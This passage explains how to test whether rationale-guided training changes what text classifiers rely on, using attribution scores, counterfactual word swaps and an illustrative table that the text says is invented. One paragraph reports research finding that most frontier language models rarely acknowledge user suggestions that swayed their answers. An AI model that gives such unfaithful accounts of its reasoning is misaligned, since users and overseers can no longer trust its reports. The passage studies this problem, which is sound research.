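*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features carry overlapping information. If "hate" and "movie" nearly always appear together in negative reviews, two training runs may produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on "hate" and the other mainly on "movie". No single ranking of the two words can be faithful to both classifiers. This is a reason to test each trained classifier separately, since averaging attributions across training runs could hide the difference.

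### Is the human rationale the right target?

A classifier may be using good evidence even if a perfectly faithful attribution disagrees with the human marks. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that when an IMDB review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT sentiment classifiers make little use of the rest of the text. An annotator might highlight "hate" and leave the rating unmarked, so a classifier that used the rating would have low plausibility, even though the rating is excellent evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Bastings and colleagues treat the rating as a shortcut, which makes sense if the classifier must also work on reviews without ratings.

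The AUC can vary between annotators even when the classifier stays the same. In the earlier example, where "movie" had the highest score and "I" the lowest, the AUC was 67 per cent with only "hate" marked. If a second annotator marks "hate this movie", the AUC rises to 100 per cent because all three marked words outscore "I", even though "movie" still ranks first.

The amount of evidence in a rationale also depends on the network. Kamp and colleagues gave four networks only the marked words from the same texts. Across the tasks, ModernBERT was generally more confident in the correct label than with the full text, while BERT was less confident. Training both networks to ignore the unmarked words could therefore remove useful evidence from BERT while helping ModernBERT.

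Ferreira and colleagues leave aside whether explanations should be plausible. Their comparisons can still show whether guidance moved attributions towards the marked words, but a developer can't tell from a low score whether the remaining words are shortcuts or good evidence that nobody marked.

### Changing the words and observing the prediction

In a counterfactual test, researchers change part of the input and see how the prediction changes, as Liu and Avci did with identity terms and Joshi and colleagues did with contrast sets. The test requires no attribution scores, and replacing "hate" with "love" leaves a natural sentence, unlike deleting the word. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, once the researcher has defined exactly which behaviour to test.

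In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used a similar test on language models. They gave the models questions together with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They then removed that information and generated four new answers. If the model had given the suggested answer, they labelled the information as follows:

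| Suggested answer appears without the information | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 time out of 4 | influential |
| 2 times out of 4 | unscored |
| 3 or 4 times out of 4 | not influential |

The information also counted as not influential if the model hadn't given the suggested answer in the first place. Removing a whole suggestion leaves an ordinary question, so this test largely avoids the problem of broken sentences.

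With only four samples, the rule can label a suggestion influential by chance. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, this happens in 5 cases out of 16, or 31 per cent. A text classifier normally gives the same probabilities each time it reads the same text, so testing it doesn't require repeated samples.

Zhou and colleagues compared these labels with the models' own statements about what they had relied on. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential user suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning then distinguished influential suggestions from others with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two groups) of 74 per cent, but its final answers remained at chance level, 50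 per cent. Much as with guided attention, training one sign of reliance didn't change another. These results concern language models' statements, not attribution scores, so they aren't direct evidence about explanation regularisation.

Zhou and colleagues caution that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer. A suggestion may strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway. The same problem arises in text classifiers when several words support one label. In "I hate this awful movie", changing either "hate" or "awful" might lower the probability of "negative" only from 0.97 to 0.95, while changing both might lower it to 0.40. Testing one word at a time would miss most of the classifier's reliance on the pair.

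### Testing one guided classifier

Several tests are needed to show convincingly that guidance increased reliance on marked words. The guided classifier should respond more than an unguided one to the same changes in marked words. It shouldn't have become more sensitive to every change, and training a classifier to attend to random words shouldn't produce the same effect. A separate test should check whether the guided classifier still follows the shortcut. Attribution methods that weren't used for guidance can add supporting evidence, preferably after they have passed a planted-evidence test on the same kind of network.

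Suppose researchers guide top-layer attention in a classifier that has learned the "movie" and "film" shortcut. They train 15 classifiers of each kind and test them all on the same negative reviews. These invented results give the average fall in the probability of "negative" after each change:

| Measurement | Labels only | Guided by human rationales | Guided by random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility AUC, top-layer attention | 36% | 79% | 34% |
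| Plausibility AUC, DecompX with head | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| Fall when "hate" becomes "love" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Fall when "movie" becomes "film" | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Fall when "this" becomes "that" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "I hate this film" labelled negative | 25% | 42% | 26% |

If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05 for each fall, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.018. The increase from 0.20 to 0.33 is about seven times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The classifiers didn't become more sensitive to a neutral change, and guidance with random words had almost no effect. These results would support the claim that human rationales made the classifiers rely more on the marked words.

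They wouldn't support the claim that the classifiers had stopped using the shortcut. The effect of changing "movie" fell by only 0.02, which could be chance. In "I hate this film", where the marked word and the shortcut point to different labels, the guided classifiers still followed the shortcut 58 per cent of the time.

The attribution scores alone would have been misleading, because the attention scores suggest a much larger change than took place and the DecompX scores suggest almost none. Attributions could still help researchers choose which words to change, especially if an unmarked word often ranks near the top. But replacing individual words would miss a shortcut such as sentence length. Testing for that would require longer and shorter versions of the same review.
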